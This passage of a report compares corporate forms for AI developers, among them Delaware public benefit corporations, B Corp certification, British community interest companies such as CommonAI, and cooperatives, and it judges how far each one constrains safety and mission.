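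Cook would "almost certainly" have dismissed the claim against the directors even without the PBC statute, under the general protections that Delaware expanded in 2025. Greco and Guarnera note that these protections also apply to conventional companies. The practical gap between the two forms may therefore be smaller than the Revlon holding suggests. A conventional board that meets the conditions for protection may escape liability for accepting a low price, but it still has a duty to seek a high one, which will matter to directors who take their duties seriously.

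Gibson Dunn warns against reading too much into the decision. It came before any trial of the facts, and the stockholders had made several damaging concessions, so a better prepared plaintiff could present a harder case. Delaware's Supreme Court could also overturn the trial court's ruling, in this case or a later one. Besides the question of enhanced scrutiny, Cook left open how strictly courts should test whether directors were informed, and whether Tilden Park and King Street together counted as controlling stockholders, who can owe duties of their own.

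### How charters can add a "must"

Delaware lets founders strengthen the weak duty in the statute. A commentary published by Mondaq notes that section 141(a) of the General Corporation Law lets a charter modify directors' powers and duties, within limits, at a PBC or a conventional company. How far an AI developer's directors must favour safety therefore depends on its charter.

Anthropic's certificate of May 2026, as CNA quotes it, commits the company to "responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long term benefit of humanity". OpenAI Group's mission, under the certificate it filed in October 2025, is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", including by conducting or funding AI research. Artificial general intelligence usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

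Anthropic's stated benefit includes building AI, and "responsibly" limits how the company should do it. OpenAI's clause describes a result for the world, which the company could in principle serve by funding other people's research. A decision to stop building advanced models would therefore be easier to reconcile with OpenAI's clause than with Anthropic's. Read literally, OpenAI's wording is also more demanding, because "ensure" implies success and no company can guarantee that a technology will benefit everyone.

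Neither clause mentions safety or defines what benefits humanity. Directors could therefore use the same wording to justify releasing a model quickly because it might help patients, or delaying it because it might harm people.

Public-benefit clauses can also change. Anthropic's first certificate, from 2021, referred to the "cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity" (Willison, 2026), which the company later replaced with the long-term benefit of humanity. The newer version arguably suits concerns about catastrophic risk better because it emphasises the distant future, but a company could use the same procedure to weaken a clause.

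OpenAI's corporate charter goes further than the statute on safety and security, where it requires directors to consider only the mission and not the interests of shareholders. Not For Private Gain had argued during the restructuring that PBC directors would owe no primary duty to OpenAI's charitable mission unless the charter created one. The group's later account confirms that the attorneys general who reviewed the plan required OpenAI to write the mission into its charter. The duty on safety and security comes from terms those officials demanded, and directors of another PBC would have no such duty unless its own charter created one.

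According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, a public benefit corporation (PBC), unlike a conventional corporation, must "advance its stated mission" and consider the interests of all stakeholders. This overstates the legal requirement. The statute requires a company to identify a benefit it will promote, but its directors only have to balance that benefit against profit. OpenAI's description fits its own charter better than it fits PBCs in general.

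Anthropic told investors in its filing that its board might not resolve conflicts in favour of shareholders, CNA reports. That is accurate, but the board also might not resolve them in favour of the public. The prospectus also says that Anthropic cannot assure investors that it will achieve its purpose, as the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) pointed out. Companies routinely include such warnings to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this one is poor evidence of insincerity, though it does confirm that investors have no guarantee that the purpose will be achieved.

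### Other states and France

Many states base their laws on the model act that B Lab promoted, which differs from Delaware's statute in several respects.

| | Delaware PBC | Model act |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | One or more specific benefits named in the charter | A material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole; specific benefits are optional |
| Directors' duty | Balance three interests | Consider the effects on shareholders, employees, customers, communities and the environment |
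| Report | To stockholders, at least every two years | To shareholders and the public every year, using a third party's standard |
| Vote to drop the status | Majority of voting shares | Two thirds |

The model act makes it harder for a company to hide poor results or abandon its status. Its general purpose is less useful as guidance for an AI developer because it would suit other kinds of business equally well. Directors still decide how much weight to give each stakeholder group.

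Nevada's benefit corporation law broadly follows the model act, but the state's general company law is unusually protective of directors. They are ordinarily liable for damages only if a breach of duty involved intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of the law. A Nevada benefit corporation can therefore have a broader purpose than a Delaware PBC, while its directors face even less risk of owing damages for neglecting that purpose.

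France created the *société à mission* (company with a mission) in 2019. A company can adopt this status by writing a purpose and social and environmental objectives into its articles. A mission committee, separate from the board and including at least one employee, monitors progress, though small companies can appoint a single person instead. An independent body must periodically check the company's performance. If the company falls short, a prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order it to stop using the label. French law therefore requires outside checks, which Delaware law does not, but the penalty is mild and the committee cannot overrule the board. The best-known companies to adopt the status, such as the food producer Danone, are not AI developers.

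### How many AI developers use the form

Benefit corporations are less common in AI than the examples of OpenAI and Anthropic suggest. The Information examined 96 American startups in its database of generative AI companies and found that only four, or about 4%, were nonprofits or benefit corporations. The article is undated, but it treats xAI's unusual structure as current, so the count probably dates from around the beginning of 2024. Many AI companies have started since then, and OpenAI has changed its form, so the figure applies only to that period.

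Other AI benefit corporations include Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former chief technology officer Mira Murati, and Elicit, which makes a research assistant for scientists.

Fundraising is the most likely reason that other companies stay away. Andrew Harper, a corporate lawyer, told The Information that most startups do not want the extra complexity and that these structures create friction for investors. Legal uncertainty has also put off established companies. The online marketplace Etsy gave it as one reason for not becoming a PBC in 2017, according to CNA. *Drakes Landing* has reduced that uncertainty for directors, but it may not reassure investors, who now know that a PBC's board can sell control without seeking the best price. National Law Review advises founders to be ready to explain to investors how the form fits their fundraising plans.

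The number of public benefit corporations is a poor measure of how much of the AI industry the form covers, because a few of them, including OpenAI and Anthropic, build some of the most capable models in the world.

### Two hard cases: xAI and Inflection AI

Elon Musk's company xAI became a Nevada benefit corporation in late November 2023. International Business Times UK's *Elon Musk-Led xAI Adopts A For-Profit Benefit Corporate Structure* quotes the purpose in xAI's filing as a "material positive impact on society and the environment, taken as a whole", which is the standard wording of the model act. xAI said publicly that it wanted to speed up scientific discovery, but the purpose in the filing mentioned neither science nor AI.

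By May 2024 xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status, at most about six months after adopting it. Musk was then suing OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its founding mission for profit. The two companies had different obligations, because OpenAI began as a charity and xAI did not. Still, xAI's change shows that the form does little to restrain owners who no longer want it. Even a two-thirds rule is no obstacle if the founder and allied investors hold two thirds of the votes. The change does not prove that xAI became less careful, because a company can change its legal status without changing how it tests its models. Showing that xAI became less careful would require evidence of what it did before and after.

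Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded Inflection AI in 2022 as a public benefit corporation, and it built a chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Suleyman and Simonyan left for Microsoft, an investor in Inflection, and most of the staff followed. Microsoft reportedly paid Inflection about $650m, mainly to license its technology. Inflection kept its public benefit status and continued as a smaller company that sold AI to businesses.

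Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, so the transfer differed from the kind of sale in *Drakes Landing*. Inflection's directors could have refused to license the technology, and their duty to balance the three interests applied to that decision. They had no comparable power to keep the staff, because California, where Inflection was based, does not enforce most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. Once the engineers joined Microsoft, a conventional company, Inflection's public-benefit clause no longer governed their work.

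It is hard to judge whether the staff's move to Microsoft harmed the public. Inflection might have run short of money anyway, and its former staff may have been just as careful there. But a benefit corporation's purpose binds its board, while much of an AI developer's value lies in the knowledge of people who are free to leave, and a better-drafted charter could not have changed that.

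## B Corp certification

A company becomes a B Corp by passing an assessment and paying an annual fee to B Lab. It can do this without becoming a benefit corporation, and a benefit corporation need not be a B Corp. The outdoor clothing company Patagonia is both. *New chapter for B Corp* (Sillitoe, 2026) lists the fashion company Mulberry among the first British businesses to certify under B Lab's latest standards, but Mulberry is not a benefit corporation because Britain has no such legal form. OpenAI's business and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, but neither appears to be a B Corp.

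B Lab's founders thought a company needed more than a change in its legal duties. One of them explains in ImpactAlpha's *Musk plays savior, Andreessen goes Marxist* that B Corp certification combines performance, accountability and transparency because none is enough alone. Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder, applied the same reasoning to OpenAI in 2024, when it was planning to become a public benefit corporation (PBC). Pioneers Post's *Is OpenAI impact washing by becoming a public benefit corporation?* (2024) reports his complaint that Delaware lets PBCs choose how to measure their social impact. Certification could fill that gap for an AI developer, but only if B Lab's standards measure the dangers of AI.

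### How a company gets the certificate

B Lab published its current standards in April 2025 and revised them that August and again in February 2026. Under the old ones, a company needed 80 points out of 200 and could make up for a bad result in one area with a good one elsewhere. B Lab has now abolished the score. A company must meet minimum requirements in each of seven areas:

- purpose and stakeholder governance;
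- climate action;
- human rights;
- fair work;
- environmental stewardship;
- justice, equity, diversity and inclusion;
- government affairs and collective action.

Larger companies must meet more and stricter requirements. B Lab's *Foundation Requirements* also sets out entry conditions. A company must have operated for at least 12 months and must comply with the law. It cannot be significantly involved in fossil fuel production, gambling, pornography, prisons, tobacco or weapons, and the usual limit is 1% of revenue from each. Unless it is very small, it must also answer 14 questions about risky practices.

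To be certified, a company must change its constitution. It must adopt the purpose of having a material positive impact on society or the environment, and require its directors to consider everyone the business affects. A British company can do this by amending its articles. An American company may have to become a benefit corporation, and Etsy gave up its certificate in 2017 rather than do so. Shareholders with enough votes can usually reverse the legal change if they accept losing the certificate, so it protects a company's mission from new owners or leaders less than B Lab suggests.

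To apply, a company assesses itself on B Lab's online platform, uploads its evidence and undergoes an audit. B Lab used to verify companies itself but is handing the work to outside auditors. According to *Important Updates*, a consultant's guide to the change, these auditors must be accredited under ISO 17021-1, an international standard for bodies that certify companies. Certification now lasts five years instead of three. Some requirements apply from the start, others from the third year and the rest from the fifth.

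At the first audit, the company has to meet only the opening requirements. B Lab's *August 2025 FAQs* (2025) confirms that it need not show how it plans to meet the later ones. A large AI developer certified in January 2027 would have to identify its most serious human rights issues straight away. It would not have to prevent or reduce the harm until 2030, when it might already have replaced its models several times.

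Annual certification fees rise with revenue, and in 2020 they ranged from $1,000 to more than $50,000 (Fortune, 2020). *B Corps*, an investigation by the Australian consumer group Choice, puts the top annual fee in Australia at $82,800, for businesses with revenue above $1bn. That is less than 0.01% of their revenue, so the fee would not deter a large AI developer. Preparing for the audit and changing how the business operates would cost far more.

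### What the standards require of AI developers

One of the 14 risk questions is whether the company distributed "a digital product that uses artificial intelligence" in the past fiscal year. A retailer with a chatbot in its app would give the same answer as the company that built the chatbot's underlying model. The question has no revenue threshold, whereas the one on unhealthy consumer products applies only if they bring in at least 10% of revenue.

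B Lab displays the answers on the company's public profile without verifying them, but it will investigate a complaint that a company has misrepresented its risks. According to B Lab's *Managing negative impact through the Foundation Requirement*, answering "yes" never disqualifies a company but usually adds requirements on governance, the environment or human rights. In one of its examples, a small company that makes half its revenue from alcohol must assess whether harm to drinkers' health is among its most serious human rights issues, draw up a human rights strategy and evaluate the results.

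A similar exercise could make a small AI company think about who its product might hurt. It would add much less at a frontier developer, because the largest companies already face all the due diligence requirements, and answering "yes" to a risk question only obliges them to consider that risk when meeting those requirements. OpenAI and Anthropic both have revenue above the second-largest size class, which Just Food gives as $350m to $1.5bn. A startup with fewer than ten workers and less than $2m in revenue does not have to answer the risk questions, however dangerous its model is.

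The table shows how the standards could apply to four concerns about AI at a large developer that B Lab classed as a service business with a "minor footprint". This category includes information and technology firms.

| Concern | Most relevant requirement | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model safety | Identify important topics that the standards omit, set targets and report progress every year | The company sets its own targets |
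| Misuse | Assess potential business clients and projects for human rights harm, and act to reduce it | Does not cover individual users |
| Training data | Comply with local and national laws | Adds little where the law is unclear |
| Data labelling | Look for gaps between pay and a living wage in service contracts | Looking for a gap does not close it |

B Lab's *Updates to new standards from second public consultation stage* (2025) describes a requirement on omitted topics, which offers the clearest way to bring model safety into the assessment. A developer could name dangerous capabilities as a topic, set a target for testing and publish its progress. But an auditor could confirm this without judging whether the tests were any good. Kassoy's objection to PBC reports, that companies choose their own measurements, would still apply.

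From the first audit, B Lab's *Impact Topic Summary for Human Rights* requires technology firms of every size to consider harm from potential "organizational clients and projects". A developer selling image recognition to a police force would therefore have to consider how the police might use it. The rule does not cover someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cyberattack, because that person is not an organisational client. From the third year, however, large companies must also work to prevent human rights harm more generally.

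The ban on weapons businesses might apply to some military AI. In February 2026 B Lab replaced broad wording about companies "linked" to the excluded industries with a specific list of ineligible products and services. A developer that sold a general-purpose model to an army could keep or lose its certification, depending on how the list treats software with both civilian and military uses.

Certification would add a useful disclosure requirement that Delaware's PBC law lacks. B Corps of every size must now disclose their material lobbying positions and political contributions, and an AI developer's position on a safety bill may matter to the public.

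To be certified, an AI developer would have to meet the standards on human rights and the other topics as well as on climate, pay and governance. It could probably do so without any outside expert testing its models. B Lab wrote the standards for businesses in general, and the AI training that B Corps receive is mostly for companies that use AI. For example, a session at the Champions Retreat (2026), a meeting for B Corps, offered tools for assessing environmental, labour and bias risks when adopting AI.

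### AI companies with the certificate

Nearly 11,000 companies are certified, but technology is one of the least represented sectors, according to McGraw Hill's *The Benefit Corporation Movement at 20* (2026). It attributes this to pressure to grow quickly, investors' expectations and governance that prioritises speed. No frontier AI developer appears to be a B Corp. Some companies whose workers label training data for AI developers are certified, including Humans in the Loop, which emphasises its work with communities affected by conflict, and Sama, which employs people in Kenya and Uganda.

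Sama has renewed its B Corp certification. AI News reports that 51% of Sama's workforce are women, that its staff have completed 30,500 online courses and that its scholarship programme has awarded $88,000 since 2018. B Lab's assessment of how a company treats workers and communities can take account of achievements like these, but it can miss other parts of Sama's record. Under the old standards, B Corps' public profiles gave scores for governance, workers, community, the environment and customers, with no separate score for AI.

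In January 2023 *Time* reported that Sama, by then a B Corp, had paid Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. Sama replied that the workers could earn up to $3.74 an hour after tax. Their work helped OpenAI build a filter for toxic content, which made a product safer for users, but it exposed the labellers to disturbing material.

The new standards deal with pay more directly but still leave room for low wages. A company must at least work towards a living wage or pay a wage agreed through collective bargaining. A company that cannot afford a living wage can take other steps, such as publishing the ratio between its highest and lowest pay. B Lab also removed "mental health" from its workplace culture requirements because it did not want employers diagnosing their staff. It told employers to measure wellbeing and psychological safety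 instead, which is reasonable for an ordinary office but may not be enough for people who read accounts of abuse all day.

Sama's certificate does not bind its customers either. A certified developer that bought labelling from Sama would have to look for living-wage gaps in the contract and, from the third year, refer to a living wage when buying services. An uncertified developer has no such obligation to B Lab, even though the price it offers limits what the supplier can pay.

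The old assessments often rewarded written commitments. B Lab published the full assessment for PortXchange, which makes software for ports and shipping companies. PortXchange received the maximum half point for its answer to a question about whether it had a formal mission statement with a social or environmental commitment. A mission statement is easy to check, but it is weak evidence of how a company behaves.

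### Whether certification changes companies

Most of the favourable statistics come from B Lab and its affiliates. The Legal 500's *Purpose & Impact* (2026) summarises a policy paper from B Lab UK, which found that British B Corps increased their turnover by 20%, about seven times the rate for all small and medium-sized businesses. Their headcount grew by 11%, compared with 2% for all such businesses.

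Some of this difference reflects the industries they are in. Over half of the B Corps were in sectors the British government classes as high-growth, compared with a quarter of businesses generally. But industry mix cannot plausibly explain the whole gap in turnover. If it were the only cause, businesses in the high-growth sectors would have had to grow by about 54% while all the others shrank by about 14%. A more likely explanation is that companies already doing well have the time and money to apply. The figures cannot separate this from any effect of certification.

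During the Covid-19 pandemic, more than 95% of B Corps stayed in operation, against 88% of similar companies, according to Duurzaam Ondernemen's *B Corp viert 20-jarig jubileum*, an article on the movement's twentieth anniversary. Certification may not explain the difference, because well-run companies are more likely both to survive a crisis and to pass an assessment. Ordinary businesses had a median score of 50.9 on the old assessment, far below the pass mark of 80, but the gap does not show whether B Corps improved in order to pass or were better from the start.

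Following the same companies over time gives better evidence. Parker, Gamble and colleagues did this in a 2019 study of North American B Corps' revenue and found that certification slowed growth in the short term. This doesn't necessarily contradict B Lab UK's figures, since fast-growing companies could slow down for a while and still grow faster than others.

We can learn little about AI from these results because they measure growth and survival, and an AI developer can grow quickly by neglecting safety. A relevant study would need some certified AI developers, and would compare their testing, incidents and release decisions before and after certification.

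### The charge that the certificate is marketing

Critics have accused B Lab of selling companies a good reputation. O'Regan, who has studied the movement for several years, told Choice that its standards were not rigorous enough and that some businesses used the certificate for greenwashing. The Grocer identifies the points system as one of the main weaknesses, since a company could do terribly on human rights and still pass. The soap maker Dr. Bronner's announced in early 2025 that it would drop its own certificate because weak standards made large multinationals look more ethical than they were. Norton recounts in *Be More* that, by the middle of that year, more than 30 B Corps had signed an open letter warning that the certificate's integrity was at risk.

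B Lab has responded with the new standards, which it had been working on since 2020. Minimum requirements in every area fix the fault The Grocer describes, and outside auditors reduce B Lab's conflict of interest in judging companies that pay it. B Lab also had a commercial reason to change, because an EU directive that applies from September 2026 restricts sustainability labels without credible independent verification. Keeping the old system would have made the logo hard to use in Europe.

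It is too early to know whether the stricter rules will change how companies behave. The first nine companies met them in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026), and the first 20 in Britain had qualified by September. Most of today's B Corps therefore earned their certification under the points system, before B Lab asked any company whether its products used AI.

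## Community interest companies

The members of a British community interest company (CIC) cannot turn it into an ordinary company, even if they all agree. By contrast, a B Corp can give up its certificate, and a Delaware PBC can drop its status if the board and a majority of the voting shares agree. The law also locks a CIC's assets to the community it serves. These rules make the CIC one of the strictest forms an AI developer can choose, but they apply to money and property and do not require a CIC to build safe products.

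The *Companies (Audit, Investigations and Community Enterprise) Act 2004* created the community interest company (CIC). A CIC can trade, borrow, employ people and own other companies. It cannot be a charity, even if its purposes are charitable, so it does not get charities' tax reliefs.

### The community interest test

The CIC Regulator, a public official, decides whether a company qualifies. The test in the Act is whether "a reasonable person might consider" that the company's activities benefit the community. The word "might" makes the test easy to pass, since a company can meet it even if many reasonable people would disagree, as long as one could reasonably think so.

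A CIC's community can be the whole population or a section of it, in Britain or abroad. The Regulator's *Community Interest Companies Guidance* (2025) gives the residents of an area as an example, and rules out "my family" and the regular drinkers of a particular beer. The community should usually be wider than the company's own members, so a club of technology firms that kept everything it made for its members could have trouble qualifying. Political campaigning organisations cannot be CICs, so a group whose main work was campaigning for AI laws would need another legal form.

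Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the directors of a company whose purpose is something other than benefiting its members to work to achieve that purpose. This duty is firmer than a PBC's duty to balance three interests, but the purpose can be anything that passes the community interest test.

A CIC must keep passing the test for as long as it exists. Each year its directors file a report with the accounts, setting out what the company did for the community, how it consulted the people affected, what it paid its directors and whether it transferred any assets for less than their value. A PBC only has to send its statement to stockholders, every two years. But the CIC report is not very demanding, since most CICs can use a simplified version and a newsletter counts as consultation under the guidance. The Regulator can investigate CICs and replace their directors, but it takes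 a "light touch" approach and does not supervise individual CICs proactively.

### The asset lock and the only exits

The asset lock allows property to leave a CIC in four ways:

- a sale to anyone at full market value;
- a transfer to another asset-locked body, such as a charity or another CIC, that the company's articles name;
- a transfer to a different asset-locked body, if the Regulator consents;
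- a transfer that benefits the community.

The asset lock preserves the value of what a CIC builds, but it doesn't control who ends up using it. Suppose a CIC has trained a model worth £50m. It cannot give the model to its directors or sell it cheaply to a company they own. It could probably publish the model for free, as a benefit to the community. It could also sell the model for £50m to a company with a poor safety record, and it could then spend the money only on its community.

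Directors' pay must be reasonable, since excessive pay would be an obvious way round the asset lock. The Regulator may treat overpayment as a breach. This limit could make it hard for an AI developer to keep directors who are researchers with much better offers elsewhere.

A company can stop being a CIC only by dissolving or by becoming a charity. It cannot become a registered society, the form many British cooperatives use, unless new regulations allow it. If it dissolves with money left over, shareholders get back no more than they paid for their shares, plus any unpaid dividend, and the rest goes to an asset-locked body. Elon Musk's xAI had dropped its benefit corporation status by May 2024, which the owners of a CIC could not have done.

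Members have more freedom to change the company's activities. They can do so by vote, subject to the Regulator's consideration, and the company remains a CIC as long as the new activities pass the community interest test. A CIC founded to make AI safer could therefore switch to reducing the price of AI.

### What investors can earn

Founders must choose between two types of CIC and cannot switch later. A company limited by guarantee usually has members instead of shareholders. Each member promises a small sum, often £1, towards the company's debts if it fails. This type of company pays no dividends. A company limited by shares can pay dividends, and its articles may restrict them to asset-locked bodies or allow private investors to receive them up to a cap.

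A community interest company (CIC) can pay its private shareholders no more than 35% of its distributable profits in dividends. If a CIC has £10m of distributable profit, these shareholders can receive at most £3.5m between them, and at least £6.5m must stay in the company or go to its community. Dividends to charities and other CICs usually fall outside this cap.

*The Community Interest Company Regulations 2005* once also limited the dividend on each share to a percentage of the price originally paid for it, set five percentage points above the Bank of England's base rate. In 2012 the CIC Association surveyed companies about the limits. According to the CIC Regulator's *Community Interest Companies*, the Association's report favoured considering an end to the link with the original share price and a higher cap on performance-related interest. The per-share dividend limit has since been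 removed, and the interest cap rose to 20% in October 2014.

Even the looser rules don't suit venture capital. Venture investors expect most of their startups to fail, so they look for a few that could return perhaps a hundred times the money invested. Suppose an investor pays £10m for 20% of a company and wants £1bn back. The table leaves out later share issues, which would reduce the investor's 20% stake.

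| How the investor gets paid | PBC | CIC limited by shares |
|---|---|---|
| Dividends alone | £1bn once the company has paid out £5bn of profit | £1bn once it has made about £14.3bn of profit |
| Company buys back the shares | Any price the two sides agree, if the company has the funds | At most £10m |
| Company closes | 20% of whatever is left | At most £10m, plus any unpaid dividend |
| Sale to another investor | £1bn once the company is worth £5bn | No fixed limit, but the buyer gets the same capped rights |

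The cap limits private shareholders to 35% of a CIC's profits, so the investor, with a fifth of the shares, can receive at most 7%. For the investor to earn £1bn in dividends, the CIC would need about £14.3bn of profit, nearly three times what a PBC would need if it paid out all its profits.

The last row matters most, because young technology companies seldom pay dividends and their investors expect to profit by selling shares. When a PBC keeps its profits, its shares become more valuable because the shareholders own what the company accumulates. But at least 65% of a CIC's profits can never reach private shareholders, so a buyer would pay much less for a share in a CIC than for one in an equally profitable PBC.

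A CIC can pay normal commercial interest on loans, but interest that depends on the company's performance is capped at 20% a year. A £10m performance-linked loan would therefore earn at most £2m a year, and with simple interest it would take 495 years to turn into £1bn. A CIC can fund itself with grants, fees, contracts and ordinary loans, but it would struggle to raise the billions that training a frontier model costs.

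### The precedent: lowRISC

The best precedent for a technology CIC in Cambridge is lowRISC, although it does not build AI. It designs computer chips and publishes the designs for anyone to use. It grew out of the University of Cambridge's computer laboratory with a private donation and a grant from Google, and registered in 2014 as a CIC limited by guarantee. It has no shares, so nobody can buy it, and it reinvests any surplus.

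Competing companies can use lowRISC as a neutral host for shared projects. Its best-known project is OpenTitan, a security chip that now ships in Chromebooks. *CommonAI* (2026), by Mishcon de Reya, a law firm that worked on the project, calls OpenTitan the first commercial chip developed as open source. A company contributing engineers to a shared design might worry that the host would later sell the results to a rival. The asset lock and the absence of shareholders reduce that worry, much as Hansmann's theory of contract failure would predict.

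Despite those protections, a company that can't buy a CIC can still fund it and help to direct it. Google has long funded lowRISC, and an earlier version of lowRISC's website listed two Google employees on a board of five. There is nothing improper about that, and Google's money may be a large part of why the chip exists.

After ten years, lowRISC was still small. Its accounts for the year to October 2024 show 22 employees, £5.6m of total assets and £3.3m of net assets, according to Endole's *Lowrisc C.I.C*. It could produce a widely used chip design with so few people and so little capital because other companies contributed to the work. Training a frontier model takes far more computing power, and nobody has shown that a CIC could pay for it.

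### CommonAI

Several of the people behind lowRISC are also behind CommonAI, which launched in September 2025. Andy Hopper, its chair, and Gavin Ferris, its chief executive, held the same positions at lowRISC, and Rob Mullins has sat on lowRISC's board. With Mike Halsall, they form Cambridge AI Venture Partners, which set up CommonAI with the investment firm Anthemis. Companies House's *Company Overview for COMMONAI LTD* shows that the company began in December 2024, and it is now called CommonAI C.I.C. Because it is limited by guarantee, it has no shares and can't pay dividends to investors.

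CommonAI C.I.C. runs what its lawyers call an engineering "club". Startups, larger companies, academics and investors join as members and take part in the programmes that suit them. They develop technology together and can use it in their own commercial products. Anthemis (2025) lists models, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), software, training data and hardware designs among the things members will share. Some of this becomes open source after a delay.

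The delay gives members a reason to pay, since they get the technology before anyone else, while the eventual release benefits people outside the club. The release probably also makes it easier to pass the community interest test, which a members-only arrangement might fail. The public benefit depends on how much CommonAI releases and how soon, because AI advances so quickly that a model released two years late might be worth very little.

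The largest programme is the Scaling Inference Lab, which tests new hardware for running trained models (inference). In February 2026 CommonAI (2026) announced that the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder, had joined as a member. ARIA provided an initial grant of £16m, nearly three times lowRISC's total assets, as part of a £50m commitment. The government has since added £20m.

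Each test system will combine one unproven technology, such as a new chip or network, with the other equipment needed to run real AI models. ARIA's *Scaling Compute* names four technology partners so far, including Lumai, which computes with light. CommonAI selects the partners, who must contribute money or technical work. In October 2026 it chose the company Kao Data to host the lab, according to *CommonAI selects Kao Data to host the UK's Scaling Inference Lab* (2026).

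A CIC suits this job well. The lab compares rival companies' products with one another and with existing equipment, and its results would be hard to trust if its owners had shares in one of the rivals. Ferris made this point at the launch when he called the CIC "unconflicted".

The claim is harder to assess for CommonAI as a whole, because much of it lies outside the asset lock. CommonAI Compute Ltd, which gives members access to AI chips, is an ordinary private company. CorpSignals' *Commonai Compute Ltd* found no published owner, so it is unclear who would receive its profits. Endole links Mullins to both companies. If the CIC overpaid CommonAI Compute for its services, money would leave the asset lock. Nobody has accused the CIC of this, and the asset lock and directors' ordinary duties would both forbid it, but an outsider would struggle to tell whether a price was fair.

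Anthemis also plans a series of CommonAI-branded venture funds, starting with one for startups that use AI in highly regulated industries. Its announcement gave finance, healthcare, critical infrastructure and cybersecurity as examples, while Tech.eu's *UK-based CommonAI launches to power AI startups with shared compute and IP* listed defence instead of cybersecurity. By investing in ordinary companies that build on the shared technology, these funds could make the hundredfold returns that a CIC rules out. This is a sensible way to combine charitable-style research with private capital, but it may give people connected with CommonAI a reason to favour certain startups when the CIC chooses partners, a conflict that the asset lock does not address.

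CommonAI's first accounts only run to the end of 2025, before the ARIA grant, so they give little indication of the organisation's present size.

### What the lock does for responsible AI

The CIC form removes some of the financial pressure to release AI too early. In the earlier example, shareholders bore the cost of a $1bn delay that mostly benefited outsiders. A CIC limited by guarantee has no shareholders to object. Its staff own no stock in it, so they are less likely to become the "superstakeholders" who gain from risky growth. No bidder can buy the company's shares and change its priorities, as Hart and Zingales feared would happen to public companies.

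A CIC still needs income, and one that relies on grants has to satisfy its funders. ARIA expects the Scaling Inference Lab to produce a new experimental system every six months, and ARIA's first £16m was less than a third of the funding it had promised. A funder with that much money still to hand over can influence a CIC's timetable without owning any of the company. ARIA is a public body and may care more about safety than a venture investor would, but the CIC rules don't guarantee that.

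The community interest test does not fill the gap. A company passes if a reasonable person might see a benefit to the community, and the test sets no standard for the risks to everyone else. A CIC that releases a powerful model for free to help small businesses might well pass, even if criminals could use the same model to attack computer networks. The Regulator doesn't test models or require a company to publish its own tests.

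Both of CommonAI's programmes are compatible with CIC status, and a conventional company could run either. The High Assurance programme develops technology for using AI where compliance, correctness or safety is critical to a business, which could make AI more dependable in a bank or hospital. The Scaling Inference Lab is part of a wider programme, for which ARIA's *Scaling Compute* (2026) sets a target of cutting the cost of running large-scale AI more than a thousandfold. Cheaper computation would help both researchers who test models for dangerous behaviour and people who want to misuse them.

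The asset lock also does not extend beyond the company. A member of CommonAI can build the shared technology into a product that it sells for profit, and the CIC rules do not apply to that product. Open-source release extends such use to anyone. lowRISC, for example, publishes its designs under permissive licences that let anyone use and modify them. If CommonAI released a model's weights on similar terms, users could remove its safeguards, and the CIC would have no practical way to withdraw the model.

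## Cooperatives

In a cooperative, the people who use the business or work in it own it and elect its board, whereas a CIC must serve a community but need not give it a vote. Cooperatives appeal to critics of the large AI companies because they give control to people who depend on a system and so have a reason to stop its developer from exploiting them. But a cooperative exists to serve its members, so its legal form protects outsiders much less.

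Very few cooperatives have built AI. The best documented is READ-COOP, which has spent seven years on one narrow task, using technology funded by public grants.

### What makes a business a cooperative

Most cooperatives follow principles published by the International Cooperative Alliance, the movement's global federation. Under these principles, members have equal votes, capital earns a limited return, and membership is voluntary and open to anyone who can use the service. Members can keep any surplus in reserve or share it according to how much business each did with the cooperative.

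Suppose a business has two owners and €90,000 to share between them. The first holds 100 shares and bought €1,000 of services from the business, while the second holds one share and bought €9,000. A conventional company would pay the first owner about €89,100. A cooperative that divided the money in proportion to their purchases would pay the first owner €9,000 and the second €81,000.

The EU's *Council Regulation (EC) No 1435/2003* created the European Cooperative Society for members from at least two EU countries. Each society needs at least €30,000 of capital, and its main purpose must be to meet its members' needs or develop their activities. Members who only invest can together hold no more than 25% of the votes.

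Britain's Co-operative and Community Benefit Societies Act 2014 requires a cooperative to be "bona fide" but doesn't define the term, so the Financial Conduct Authority, which registers these societies, relies largely on the International Cooperative Alliance's principles. In the United States, cooperative law varies by state. UC ANR's *Basic Corporate Documents*, a guide to drafting a cooperative's founding papers, explains what California's statute requires.

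| | EU regulation | UK 2014 Act | California statute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Votes | One each; national law may allow up to five for members who use the cooperative more | One each, as a matter of the regulator's policy | One each, with exceptions for cooperatives whose members are other cooperatives |
| Return on capital | Limited; a cooperative can ban payouts altogether | No more than it takes to attract the capital, under the regulator's policy | Limited |
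| Reserves | At least 15% of each surplus until the reserve reaches €30,000 | The society's rules decide | The cooperative's own documents decide |
| Assets on closure | In principle, to another cooperative or a public-interest purpose | Members can share them if the rules allow it | To a charitable trust only if the articles say so |

Cooperatives are generally easier to change than CICs, whose asset lock is permanent. Members of a British cooperative society can turn it into an ordinary company if at least half of them vote and three quarters of those voting agree. They may have a financial reason to do so. In the 1990s members of many British building societies, which are mutuals under a separate law, voted to turn them into banks in return for shares or cash.

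### Who the members are

Cooperatives differ in who can be a member. The staff own a worker cooperative, and the customers own a user cooperative. In a data cooperative, members pool information about themselves and decide together who may use it. A multi-stakeholder cooperative gives votes to several groups, such as workers, customers and investors.

It also matters whether a cooperative builds AI or only uses it. Scholz and Tortorici, in *5 Ways Cooperatives Can Shape the Future of AI*, define AI cooperatives as organisations that develop or govern AI on cooperative principles. But most of their early examples are large farming cooperatives that use AI. IFFCO uses it for fertiliser, FrieslandCampina to check the quality of dairy products and Fonterra to analyse milk production. Farmers who own such a business can vote on how it uses AI, but that gives them no control over a developer that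 supplies the system.

### READ-COOP

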